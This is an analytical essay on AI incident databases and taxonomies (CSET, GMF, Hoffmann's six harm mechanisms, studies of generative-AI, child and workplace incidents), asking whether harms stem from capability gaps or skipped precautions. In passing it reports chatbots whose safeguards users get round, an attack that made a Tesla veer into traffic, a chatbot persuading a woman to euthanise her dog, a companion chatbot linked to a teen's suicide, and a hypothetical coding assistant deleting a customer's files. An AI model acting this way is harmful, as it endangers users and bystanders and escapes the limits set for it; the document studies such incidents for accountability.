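Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page. Colleagues then reviewed the classifications, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. This procedure is more careful than the MIT repository's, in which one person coded each entry. But CSET has not published a kappa or any other agreement figure with the results, so readers cannot tell which fields are reliable. The data needed to calculate one may exist, since the database has separate pages for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Paeth and colleagues report that rewriting the definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not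 remove it, partly because annotators differ in culture and personal experience.

Sources differ on how many incidents CSET coded. Paeth and colleagues reported 214 in September 2024, and Hoffmann refers to more than 200. CSET (2023), in documentation it later updated, says it applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when annotation ended. Timing is unlikely to explain the higher figure, since Paeth and colleagues published their count three months later. More plausibly, the higher figure includes incidents that annotators started but that never received complete published codes. The database's charts support this reading. They contain 268 sector labels, and an incident can have several, so they probably cover well under 300 incidents. The best figure for published codes is therefore 214.

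Many of the coded incidents did not meet CSET's definition of AI harm. Of the 268 sector labels, 174 (65%) belong to incidents that did, including 14 of 16 in law enforcement but only 6 of 15 in education. The charts do not show which of the definition's four elements the other incidents lacked. The software may not have been AI, its behaviour may have had no clear link to the harm, or nobody may have suffered a harm that CSET counts.

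CSET's categories outlived its annotation project. The MIT AI Risk Initiative based ten of the thirteen harm categories in its tracker on them.

### The field that the second edition dropped

The first edition did have a field for technical causes. McGregor (2021) announced that edition in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* in July 2021, when the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, still housed the AIID. A changing group of Georgetown students had applied it to every incident then in the archive. It was also the basis for a policy brief, *AI Accidents*, in which Arnold and Toner (2021) argue that machine learning is fragile and that even the most advanced systems can fail unpredictably. OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021) summarises the brief's three classes of accident as failures of specification, robustness and assurance.

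The same three classes were the values of the field "Causative factors within AI system". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, which holds 100 coded incidents, gives these figures:

| Value | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really wanted | 45 |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its environment, a change in it, or the inputs it received | 35 |
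| Assurance | Nobody could adequately monitor or control the system during operation | 16 |
| Unknown or unclear | | 22 |

The figures add up to 118 because a coder could choose more than one factor. The set of incidents was unusual. Much of the archive's early data came from people at the Partnership's member organisations, and McGregor gives this as a major reason why companies such as Google and Facebook appeared so often. The archive also contained few deepfakes at the time. The coders marked 72 of the 100 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and only 4 as deliberate or expected. The MIT tracker's language model later coded a far larger share as intentional in a much larger archive.

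The second edition has no field for the type of technical failure. Other fields changed too:

| | First edition (2021) | Second edition (2022–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence of harm | Harm caused, near miss or unclear | Tangible harm as an event, near miss or issue; three kinds of intangible harm |
| Severity | Five levels, from negligible to critical | No scale, but numbers of deaths and injuries |
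| Link between system and harm | No field | Yes, no or maybe |
| Intent | Accident, deliberate or expected, or unclear | Whether someone built or deployed the system to do harm, and whether the reported harm was the expected one |
| Abnormal operating conditions | No field | Free text, usually blank |
| Type of technical failure | Specification, robustness, assurance or unclear | No field |

Hoffmann and Frase do not explain why the field disappeared, but their framework suggests two likely reasons. One is that companies rarely publish technical information about their systems, so news reports often leave it out. The second edition's guidance for a free-text field on AI methods warns that annotators will probably not know enough to fill it in. The other reason is that a system can do harm without failing, for instance when a fraudster uses a system that is working correctly. Hoffmann and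 Frase left open how the AI has to be involved so that the definition would cover such cases.

The dropped field would not have separated capability gaps from process failures anyway. The warehouse robot's failure to recognise a reflective coat counts as a robustness failure whether or not the manager skipped the test. "Specification" is even broader, because almost any unwanted behaviour departs from what somebody intended. "Assurance" comes closest to recording a missing precaution, but a coder would use it both when no method of monitoring the system existed and when one existed but nobody had installed it. Still, the field at least recorded something about the failure itself. The AI Incident Database now lists only the second edition among its applied taxonomies, so a reader who starts there will not find the 100 older codes.

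### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann returned to the question of how harm comes about. While applying the harm framework to more than 200 incidents, she and her colleagues had noticed that the chains of harm followed recurring patterns. Her 2025 study sorts these into six mechanisms, divided by whether anyone intended the harm:

| Mechanism | What happens | Who intends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | The developer, and usually the user |
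| AI misuse | Someone uses a system to do harm, against the developer's intentions | The user |
| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack makes the system act, or fail to act, in a way that does harm | The attacker |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions, degrades or produces biased output | Nobody |
| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising a system miss its mistakes or do not overrule it | Nobody |
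| Integration harm | A system that works as intended does harm because of the setting in which somebody uses it | Nobody |

Harm by design includes harm from weapons and from apps that make fake nude images. In a less obvious case, the South Korean internet company Naver allegedly adjusted its shopping and video search algorithms to favour its own services over competitors'. If so, Naver intended both the algorithms' behaviour and the resulting harm to competitors.

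In misuse, the developer does not share the user's aim. In 2023, users of the online forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice generator to make hateful and violent recordings in celebrities' voices. More specialized systems can also be misused. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers", and because no such product exists, Google's image search had no other pictures to show people who searched for the phrase.

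Most of the attacks on AI systems in the AIID are experiments by security researchers, such as one that exploited flaws in Tesla's driver-assistance software to make a car accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic. According to Hoffmann, real attacks are more often attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. Such attempts frequently lead to misuse, so the same incident can involve both mechanisms.

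Her clearest example of an AI failure comes from Arkansas. The state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give people with disabilities, based on their answers to a health questionnaire. Many recipients lost a large share of their hours although their condition had not changed since the previous year. It later emerged in court that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and that it had miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. This looks like a process failure, because the agency could have compared the new hours with the old ones, or checked the calculation for a few people with common conditions, without any new research. The Arkansas software may not count as AI under the harm taxonomy,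 which excludes rule-based algorithms.

Hoffmann's most detailed example of failed human oversight involves English tests for immigrants to the United Kingdom. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test in place of several candidates. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, and staff declared more than half of those invalid. The British government cancelled visas and began deportations based on the results.

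Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers trusted the software too much and stayed close to its first judgement, two well-known biases. This is plausible, though she notes that it is unclear whether the reviewers had relevant expertise or training. The software also failed, so the case belongs under AI failure as well. As with Arkansas, an ordinary check could have caught the problem, since a system that accuses 97% of candidates is obviously suspect, but nobody appears to have looked at the overall rate.

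Other oversight failures are harder to prevent. American doctors use a tool, NarxCare, that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Doctors are supposed to treat the score as information, but in some states law enforcement can look at the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licence follow the score closely, and patients with chronic pain have more trouble getting medication. Training doctors to spot errors would do little to reduce that fear.

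Integration harm is the mechanism furthest from a technical fault. Starbucks deployed software that assigned shifts according to the number of customers it predicted for each store. Workers' schedules changed at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. The software saved money, as Starbucks intended, but the company had not considered its employees' need for predictable hours and income. In Chicago, ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before. A 2024 evaluation found that officers responded more slowly to emergency calls as a result. Testing either system only for accuracy would not have revealed the harm.

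### A random sample of 200 incidents

Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from incidents that were not randomly selected, and the AIID had grown by more than half since she started in 2023. She therefore also coded a random sample of 200 incidents.

Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%) to AI failure, far more than to any other mechanism. If the coding is right, the 95% confidence interval for the whole archive is about 38% to 51%. The counts for the mechanisms do not add up to 200 because an incident can have more than one. A further 48 incidents were either misuse or harm by design, but she could not tell which. An outsider who sees a fake video usually cannot tell whether its maker abused a general-purpose model or used one built for the purpose. Both mechanisms count as intentional, so the doubt does not affect the balance between intended and unintended harm. It does affect the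 remedy, which is to stop the user in cases of misuse and the developer in cases of harm by design.

Hoffmann describes this second stage as a validation. She was able to apply her categories to newer incidents, but she reports no second coder and no agreement figure, so it is unclear whether someone else would apply them the same way. The sample may also have overlapped with her earlier work. If she drew it at random from the whole archive of about 1,200 incidents, more than 200 of which she had already used, the 200 she picked would include about 35 of those on average.

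Some of the categories are close enough that two coders might not agree on which applies. Hoffmann lists at least eleven wrongful arrests under AI failure because facial recognition software had matched the wrong person. But police officers had to act on those matches, so a second coder could reasonably classify the arrests as failures of human oversight. Assigning only oversight would lower the count of 89, while assigning both mechanisms would leave it unchanged.

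Hoffmann acknowledges that the AIID probably contains too few integration harms and relatively many cases of misuse, because journalists prefer striking events. Some harms, such as the energy that AI consumes or students' growing dependence on it, seldom appear as separate incidents. Her claim that harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities needs caution too. Her many examples of harm from simple, single-purpose systems show that a system need not be powerful to hurt people. But measuring a correlation would require data on each system's capabilities and on how widely people use it, and she coded neither.

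### What happens to the unclear cases

Hoffmann describes intention as a spectrum, from consequences that nobody could have foreseen to plainly deliberate harms. Many incidents lie in between, where developers or deployers neglected to consider the effects or recklessly ignored harm that was easy to foresee. Judging these cases requires knowing what the company discussed before it acted, and outsiders rarely know this. Her rule is to count harm as unintentional unless there is evidence that it was intentional.

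The rule mainly affects the boundary between integration harm and harm by design. For example, Hoffmann classifies the hardship caused by Starbucks's scheduling software as integration harm because she thinks it unlikely that the company intended it. If an internal memo showed that managers knew what the schedules would do to workers and used them anyway, another coder could classify the harm as harm by design. Under the MIT definition of intent, which covers expected harms, the memo would probably be enough to classify the harm as intentional.

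Presuming innocence is reasonable when evidence is missing, but it weakens Hoffmann's claim that most incidents arise from unintentional mechanisms. It adds cases to the unintentional side, and she does not say how many. The rule also groups carelessness and recklessness with harm that people honestly did not foresee, although careless or reckless people are the most likely to have skipped a known precaution. Hoffmann suggests a finer scale of intention for future work, but even a scale with a separate step for negligence would need the same missing evidence about what people knew and when.

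### Practices that do not work and practices that nobody applies

Hoffmann comes close to distinguishing capability gaps from process failures in her discussion of AI failures. She argues that if people used the systems as the developers instructed, such incidents show that existing practices for evaluating systems and managing their risks are not yet effective enough, that developers and deployers do not apply them sufficiently, or both.

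The inference is sound but nearly true by definition. If a system fails while people are using it properly, then whatever was supposed to prevent the failure either did not work or was not in place. This would be true of a single incident, so having 89 of them is no evidence about which explanation is more common. The inference would hold even if 88 of the 89 failures came from skipped precautions. It also depends on the system being used properly, and news reports often omit whether the user followed the instructions.

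"Not yet effective enough" is also different from a capability gap. Hoffmann notes that few agreed standards for testing AI systems exist, and that companies are unlikely to pay for costly measures, such as tests in real conditions or audits after release, unless the law requires them. A test can be well known to researchers without being part of any standard. If a company follows every standard but omits such a test, the resulting harm would appear to show that existing practices are inadequate, even though a known method could have prevented it.

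Hoffmann goes further in her comments on the sample and takes the number of failures as a sign that people keep deploying AI for tasks it "cannot (yet) reliably perform". This explanation, a performance limit, fits some of her cases better than others. Driver-assistance systems have trouble with situations that human drivers manage, but the Arkansas software contained specific errors in its treatment of particular illnesses, and nothing in the account suggests that correct calculations were beyond anyone's ability.

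Some of the best candidates for capability gaps are in her other categories. She reports that people still get round the safeguards of extensively tested chatbots, and that a defence against one attack often fails against similar ones. She also calls the reduction of bias in human oversight an unsolved problem. Explanations of a system's output are meant to help people question it, but they have sometimes made people trust it more, and people who know more about AI can reject good advice from it. Several of the six mechanisms therefore include both harms with known remedies and harms without them, so counting only AI failures would miss some capability gaps.

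A coder also has to decide whether to ask about the failure or the harm. Hoffmann expects some AI failures even under strict regulation, and she recommends that deployers set up complaint procedures in which a person reviews the system's decisions. Such a procedure would not have corrected the Arkansas software in advance, but it could have restored people's care hours long before a court case did. Even if no one could have foreseen the error, this practice, which public agencies already knew, would have prevented most of the harm. A coder working from the first reports of the cuts would have been unlikely to identify either the error or the ignored complaints as causes, because only a lawsuit revealed the error.

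## The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

CSET stopped coding technical causes after its first round, but the AIID also hosts a taxonomy devoted to them, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor, the AIID's founder, designed it for records that rarely contain a technical explanation. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes that experts infer the likely fault from the system's purpose and how its developers probably built it. ("Open source" here refers to public reporting, not to software.) The resulting codes describe technical faults more specifically than CSET's three classes did. But some of them reflect what experts expect of such systems more than what happened in the incident, and none records whether anyone could have prevented the fault.

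### Three layers and two confidence labels

An annotator labels each incident on three layers:

| Layer | Question | Examples of labels | What outsiders can usually know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | What was the system for? | Translation, Face Recognition | Nearly always clear from the reports |
| Methods and technologies | How did its developers build it? | Transformer Neural Network, Collaborative Filtering | Clear in many cases |
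| Failure causes | What technical fault led to the harm? | Concept Drift, Distributional Bias | Mostly a matter of expert judgement |

Concept drift means the world has changed since the system was trained, so the patterns it learned no longer hold. Distributional bias usually means the training data over- or under-represented some groups or situations.

Classifications become less certain from goals to methods to failures because the evidence gets harder to obtain. Any reporter can see that software translates text, and a company announcement may name the technology behind it. But the fault usually lies in training data or code that only the company can inspect. The layers also build on each other, so a wrong guess about the technology can lead to a wrong guess about the fault.

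Annotators mark each label as either "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known technical failure as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the system's failure, and a potential one as one that "probably" did. A fault that an annotator thinks is merely possible therefore does not qualify as potential. An annotator can mark a fault as known without an investigation having confirmed it, because the label expresses the annotator's confidence.

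### How expert knowledge fills the gaps

The annotation workflow has six steps:

1. Read the reports and label the system's goal.
2. Retrieve incidents in the archive that have the same goal label.
3. Gather technical knowledge that bears on the new incident and the similar ones.
4. Use all of this to label the methods that the system probably used.
5. Search the archive again, this time for incidents with the same method labels.
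6. Label the failure causes, using the reports, the goal and method labels, the failure labels of similar incidents, and expert knowledge.

For each label, the annotator selects passages from the reports that support it and can add comments explaining the choice. Readers can then check whether a label came from the reporting or from the annotator's experience. Annotators also create new labels when none fits, so the list of labels grows as they work through the archive.

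### An arrest over "good morning"

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the workflow with incident 72. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted a photo of himself next to a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. According to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated "Good morning" as "Attack them"* (2017), the police had received several complaints about the post and acted on them because attackers had used bulldozers before. They released the man after several hours.

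Here are the labels, with the closest support for each:

| Layer | Label | Closest support |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Translation | The reports describe a post that Facebook "wrongly translated" |
| Method | Neural Network | Facebook had "shifted to neural machine translation" that August |
| Method | Distributional Learning | General knowledge of how such translation systems learn from text |
| Failure cause | Limited Training Data | The "large number of dialects" makes Arabic difficult for translation software |
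| Failure cause | Distributional Bias | The passage on dialects, similar incidents, and general knowledge of bias in machine learning |

In the similar incidents, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. Both involve prejudice against a group, which may have made a bias label seem natural for the arrest too, although the mistranslation of a greeting involves no obvious prejudice.

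The goal is beyond dispute, and the "Neural Network" label is well supported. A news report in the AI Incident Database's record repeats Facebook's announcement, and *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation*, by Facebook's engineers, describes the network in some detail. The evidence for the failure causes is much weaker. The sentence about dialects, which also appears in Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest*, is a general remark that would fit almost any mistranslation from Arabic.

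Linguists and other readers of a language blog tried to work out what had gone wrong at the time, in the comments on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). They came up with several explanations:

- The greeting was colloquial, so it may have been missing from the formal texts on which Facebook trained the system.
- The software may have swapped one letter of an unfamiliar word, which would turn the greeting into "slaughter them".
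- It may have chosen a rare dictionary meaning of the verb, "to attack by morning".
- It may have translated from Arabic to English and then to Hebrew, losing the sense on the way. The blog's author replied that this did not match the newspaper's account.

The first explanation agrees with the "Limited Training Data" label. Google Translate also got the phrase wrong (as "become them", according to Quartz), which suggests that the phrase was difficult for more than one system, but that is compatible with the letter swap too. The explanations suggest different remedies, such as collecting more colloquial text or preventing the software from guessing at unfamiliar words. One commenter noted that people had alerted Facebook, but the company had not yet replied in the discussion. "Limited Training Data" is therefore a reasonable guess that outsiders could not confirm.

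None of the labels covers the police's failure to have an Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. That check would have prevented the arrest whatever was wrong with the software. The arrest was therefore a process failure, which an annotator looking only for technical faults cannot record.

### The most frequent failure labels

Pittaras and McGregor began with 41 incidents, about 12% of the archive at the time. PhD-level specialists in machine learning and AI safety assigned each incident an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes, which implies about 304 labels in total. They marked 48.7% of the labels, or about 148, as known, meaning they were nearly certain of them, and the rest as potential. If nearly all the goals were known, as Pittaras and McGregor expect, only about 40% of the methods and failure causes were known.

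By the time Paeth and colleagues reviewed the archive, 188 of its more than 750 incidents had GMF labels. The AI Incident Database gives counts for only the five most frequent labels of each kind. For failure causes, as of July 2026, they are:

| Failure label | Known | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | 24 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Not in the top five |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Not in the top five |
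| Distributional Bias | 39 | 25 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Not in the top five |
| Limited Dataset | Not in the top five | 26 |
| Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | Not in the top five | 20 |
| Underfitting | Not in the top five | 15 |

Since an incident can have several labels and annotators do not rank them, the most frequent label is not necessarily the most important cause. The counts also depend on which incidents the annotators covered. The most common known goals are autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, and face recognition, with 24. Both kinds of system constantly encounter conditions that differ from their training data, which probably helps explain why generalization failure is the most common failure label. Pittaras and McGregor describe their initial set as representative, but they also describe it as the first 12% of the database, and the oldest entries in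 an archive are seldom representative of the whole.

Surprisingly, the failure causes look no less certain than the technologies. Known labels make up 68% of the failure labels in the table and 63% of the technology labels. But the top-five lists may leave out potential labels spread across many rarer categories. Some "known" failures are also easy to be sure of because they describe what an outsider can see. If a car brakes for a shadow, for example, it almost certainly failed to generalize, but saying so adds little to saying that it made a mistake. Labels that would explain the mistake, such as "Limited Dataset" and "Underfitting" (the model did not learn the patterns in its data well enough), make the top five only as potential causes. "Limited Dataset" could still have up to 36 known incidents, so the top-five lists don't show how often annotators knew the deeper cause.

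### Whether a remedy existed

Suppose a face recognition system misidentifies Black people more often than white people, and an annotator labels the fault "Distributional Bias". The misidentification would be a process failure if the developer used an unbalanced set of photographs when a better one was available and never compared error rates between groups. It would be a capability gap if the developer balanced the data and ran every known test, but the bias came from something nobody knew how to detect and there was no known way to use the system safely. The label would be correct in both cases. Similarly, both versions of the warehouse accident would probably be labelled "Generalization Failure".

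Combinations of labels come closer to answering the question. Pittaras and McGregor mention systems whose distributional bias nobody can diagnose or fix because the underlying model lacks transparency. This combination would be good evidence of a capability gap if no method existed for seeing inside the model. But the label "Lack of Transparency" also covers models that are opaque because their owner keeps them secret, or because a developer chose a complicated design where a simple one would have worked.

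Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that incidents tend to have several kinds of cause, not only technical faults, and that safe design requires organisational processes as well as technical changes. Their first labels reflect the perspective of machine-learning engineers, and they planned to involve people with expertise in ethics, governance and human factors. Such people might well notice that a test had been skipped, but they would need a category in which to record it.

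A taxonomy with those categories might have difficulty getting into the AI Incident Database. Under the database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), the categories of new taxonomies should describe incidents objectively, without blaming the parties involved. "No record of a test before deployment" could probably meet this standard, but "negligence" could not. The rule is sensible for an archive of unproven allegations, but a code for process failures would have to be worded carefully.

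### Expert expectations as findings

A more basic problem with the six-step workflow is that most of the information used to infer a cause comes from outside the incident. The annotator uses the reports, the goal, the methods, the failure labels of similar incidents, and general technical knowledge, but only the reports contain direct evidence about the event. If they contain nothing about the cause, the annotator can only say what usually goes wrong with systems of this type.

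Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

odds of a cause after reading the reports = odds beforehand × (probability of such reports if this was the cause / probability of such reports if it was not)

If the reports would read the same whatever the cause, the fraction in brackets equals 1, so the workflow leaves the annotator's odds unchanged.

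Counting potential labels can exaggerate how common a cause is. Suppose experts believe that limited training data causes 70% of a certain type of translation error, and the archive contains 100 such errors with no information about their causes. Limited data is the probable cause of each one, so a consistent annotator will apply the potential label to all 100. The label will then appear in 100% of cases, although the experts believe limited data causes only 70%. The labels would be the same if the experts were wrong and the true figure were 40%.

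The labels can then reinforce each other, because annotators consult the labels of similar incidents. An annotator who sees twenty earlier translation errors attributed to limited data may treat these labels as twenty separate observations, when they could all come from the same belief. In the February 2023 version of their paper, Pittaras and McGregor also plan to show new annotators the labels that other people have assigned, to encourage them to consider the incident from several sides. This would probably increase agreement between annotators but might not make the labels more accurate. Pittaras and McGregor treat high disagreement as a sign that an incident is hard to diagnose, but low disagreement could just mean that the annotators share an assumption or have copied each other. The paper contains no kappa or other agreement figure.

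Expert inference is still useful. Doctors also start from the common causes of a symptom, and an engineer building a translation system would benefit from a list of faults that experts expect. Paeth and colleagues report that the archive's Risk Checklists feature uses GMF labels to retrieve incidents involving similar systems. But expected faults are poor evidence of how often each fault causes harm.

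The supporting passages partly solve this problem, because researchers can count only the labels whose passages contain evidence about the cause, leaving out those supported by passages like the remark about Arabic dialects. They could also test experts' inferences by having the experts label an incident from its early news coverage and comparing those labels with the findings of a later official investigation. Pittaras and McGregor do not report doing either.

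The fatal Uber crash in Arizona would be a good test case. *Incident 4* in the AI Incident Database has 25 reports on it, dated from the day after the crash to 2022. In the first days, experts called it a "catastrophic failure" of self-driving technology. Some weeks later, the press reported a fault in the software that decides how the car reacts to objects it has detected. The police then said that the safety driver had apparently been streaming a television show and that the crash was avoidable. The federal investigation later found that the developers had not designed the system to detect jaywalking pedestrians.

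An expert who labelled the crash in its first week might have suspected the car's sensors. An expert who had read the federal findings would have seen that the design did not account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. That omission points to a process failure, because such crossings are predictable. The archive lists GMF among the taxonomies applied to this crash, but GMF classifies technical faults and has no obvious place for the driver's role.

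### Coverage and new kinds of system

Pittaras and McGregor wrote that they were preparing to apply the taxonomy to the whole database. They estimated that labeling an incident takes 20 to 30 minutes when the annotator has to devise new labels, and 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels exist. At the faster rate, one person could label 1,600 incidents in about 80 to 130 hours. The low estimate is a little worrying because an average record has about four reports, and anyone who reads them and chooses seven labels in five minutes will have to rely heavily on what such incidents usually look like.

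According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, none of the AIID's taxonomies, including GMF, covers all of its incidents. Krawczyk and colleagues find that most reports have only basic data and that taxonomy labels remain underused. The machine coding with the MIT categories covered about five times as many incidents as GMF.

Full coverage would not make sense for GMF anyway. Paeth and colleagues explain that the taxonomy classifies technical failures, while the archive also includes harm from systems that worked as intended, such as deepfakes and some harms to society at large. About half of the incidents in the MIT tracker are intentional, so a large part of the archive may be out of scope. Incidents that unfold over years are also difficult to classify, because a company may replace the model or add safeguards, and each version can have its own faults.

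Newer systems can also make a taxonomy outdated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that a taxonomy of methods written before the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, would now put most incidents under "other". GMF came later, in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it has a "Transformer" label, which annotators had applied as a potential technology to 33 incidents by July 2026. Annotators can also add labels, so they do not need an "other" category.

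A more likely difficulty for GMF is that "Transformer" fits too many new incidents. If a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files both use transformers, the fifth step of the workflow would treat them as similar, though their faults may have little in common. Failure labels such as "Underfitting" come from systems trained for a single task and are less informative about a general-purpose chatbot. Annotators can create better labels, but unless they also apply them to older incidents, old problems will look recent.

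Language models have begun to do a similar job. The MIT incident tracker now lists possible causes for each AIID incident, which a model identifies from the same public reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot with ten incidents did not check these causes. Because language models are trained on a lot of writing about why AI systems fail, they can produce a plausible cause for almost any incident, even when the reports contain no evidence of one.

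## Studies that code failure types in selected incidents

Several newer studies cover human failures as well as the technical faults that GMF records. Most examine one part of the public record, such as incidents involving generative AI, children or workplaces, and code how the harm arose. Some of their categories describe what developers, companies or users failed to do, and process failures should appear in those categories.

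### Counting every failure or only the nearest one

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They went through the AIID and AIAAIC by hand and kept 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software selects its entries. Their codebook started from an existing list of engineering failures and from the MIT causal variables. The engineering list did not fit the many incidents in which the trouble lay in how people used the system, so they added categories for use. The result has 14 failure modes, grouped by the stage at which each arises:

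| Stage | Failure modes (number of incidents) | Incidents in this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor-quality training data (25), resource demands (3) | 112 (22%) |
| Development and evaluation | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), lack of robustness against adversarial prompting (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of commonsense reasoning (2) | 118 (24%) |
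| Release | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about the model's capabilities or limitations (3) | 9 (2%) |
| Use | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) | 301 (60%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because coders recorded every failure mode that applied. Two authors trained together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and settled every disagreement by discussion. The article does not report how often they agreed before discussion. Where the reports did not show whether anyone had suffered harm, the coders assumed the worst case. For example, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded the incident as though this had been the wrong decision.

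Malicious use, the most common failure mode, consisted largely of deepfakes used for impersonation, fake pornography, political deception and fraud. Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system. Li and colleagues conclude that testing a model's capabilities mainly protects its users, and that policymakers should prioritize non-technical measures such as public education about AI. They call their analysis strictly correlative. They point out that companies have little reason to publish the problems they find during design and testing, so the small number of release failures may partly reflect what journalists can find out.

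Recording every applicable failure has a clear advantage in the cases where lawyers filed court documents with citations that a chatbot had invented. The coders marked both hallucination and improper use, meaning the user's failure to properly review output for a task that requires professional training. Li and colleagues consider both failures necessary for the harm. The hallucination is a performance limit, and not looking up the citations is a process failure, because lawyers already knew how to check whether a case exists.

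*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of 1,331 incidents involving children, takes the opposite approach and allows only one failure mode per incident. Its sample is also quite different. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of the incidents (86%), AIAAIC supplied 141 and the AIID 47. The researchers included an incident if AI was materially involved, at least one affected person was under 18, and the report had enough detail to code a harm and a failure mode. Two team members coded the incidents independently and then agreed on a final code:

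| Family of failures | Largest failure modes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and contextual deployment | Violation of contextual norms (398), governance or regulatory noncompliance (227), overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design (146) | 779 (59%) |
| Misuse or abuse | Malicious use (228) | 297 (22%) |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | General robustness or reliability failure (128), hallucination or fabrication (47) | 196 (15%) |
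| Privacy and data governance | Privacy or confidentiality leakage | 59 (4%) |

The researchers measured how well coders agreed before discussion on a random sample of 150 incidents, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. By convention, firm conclusions require an alpha above 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. The failure mode result is at the bottom of that range, and the researchers treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

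The coders disagreed most about whether an incident was a violation of contextual norms or governance noncompliance, and whether a use was improper or malicious. Each pair belongs to a single family, so the family totals are probably more reliable than the counts for individual failure modes. This supports the study's main conclusion that tests of the model alone cannot predict the kinds of harm to children that reports most often describe. The team recommends measures such as reliable age checks and verifying that people have consented to appear in generated images.

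Counting only one failure mode per incident makes the model-related share look more certain than it is. At a high school in the Baltimore area, a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a robustness failure. They also noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before police responded, but they treated this as a contributing failure, which the totals exclude. In another case, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The researchers coded this as overreliance or misleading design, and the totals again exclude the lack of any referral to crisis support.

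The codebook has a category for inadequate oversight, but at most 8 of the 779 incidents have that code, because the three largest failure modes in its family account for all the others. This low count does not show that missing oversight rarely harms children, since cases like the one in Baltimore are coded as technical failure.

The two studies' shares are not comparable even where the labels match. Li and colleagues use "failure to comply with contextual norms" for a system that disappoints its users, for instance by producing gibberish. In the study of children, a violation of contextual norms usually means that a company deployed a system in an inappropriate setting or left it unsuitable for the people there. Snap, for example, released a chatbot that discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The shares for this label, 7% and 30%, therefore measure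 different things. Malicious use means the same in both studies, but its shares, 40% and 17%, differ at least partly because one study covers only generative AI and allows several codes per incident.

### Tracing workplace incidents to developers

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, make the strongest claim about developers. They argue that many workplace incidents happen because developers build systems with different traits from those that workers need. Their method has four steps:

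1. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, read the AIID's 1,256 incidents up to November 2025 and marked 286 as having occurred at work.
2. The model matched these to a list of 171 job tasks, such as drafting a legal document. This left 214 incidents with 482 "task occurrences", since one incident can involve several tasks.
3. For each task occurrence, the model considered twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative and practical, or fast and explainable. It judged whether the system had shown too much of one trait and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite one.
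4. The researchers compared the results with a survey of 202 workers and 197 developers, who had rated which traits an AI system should have for each task.

An incident counts as caused by "misaligned AI" if the system showed a trait, the opposite trait would have prevented the incident, and the surveyed workers preferred that opposite trait. Of the 214 incidents, 179 (84%) met these criteria. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the misaligned task occurrences, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". In the legal sector, the typical problem was overly imaginative systems that made up references.

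Two researchers checked each of the model's three coding steps on 100 incidents. The final kappa between the model and the researchers' consensus was 0.85 for whether the incident happened at work, 0.97 for the tasks and 0.90 for the traits. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers revised the instructions for the first two steps after seeing the model's errors, then measured agreement on the same 100 incidents. For the tasks and traits, they also judged whether they agreed with the model's answers, which is easier than coding the incidents from scratch and comparing.

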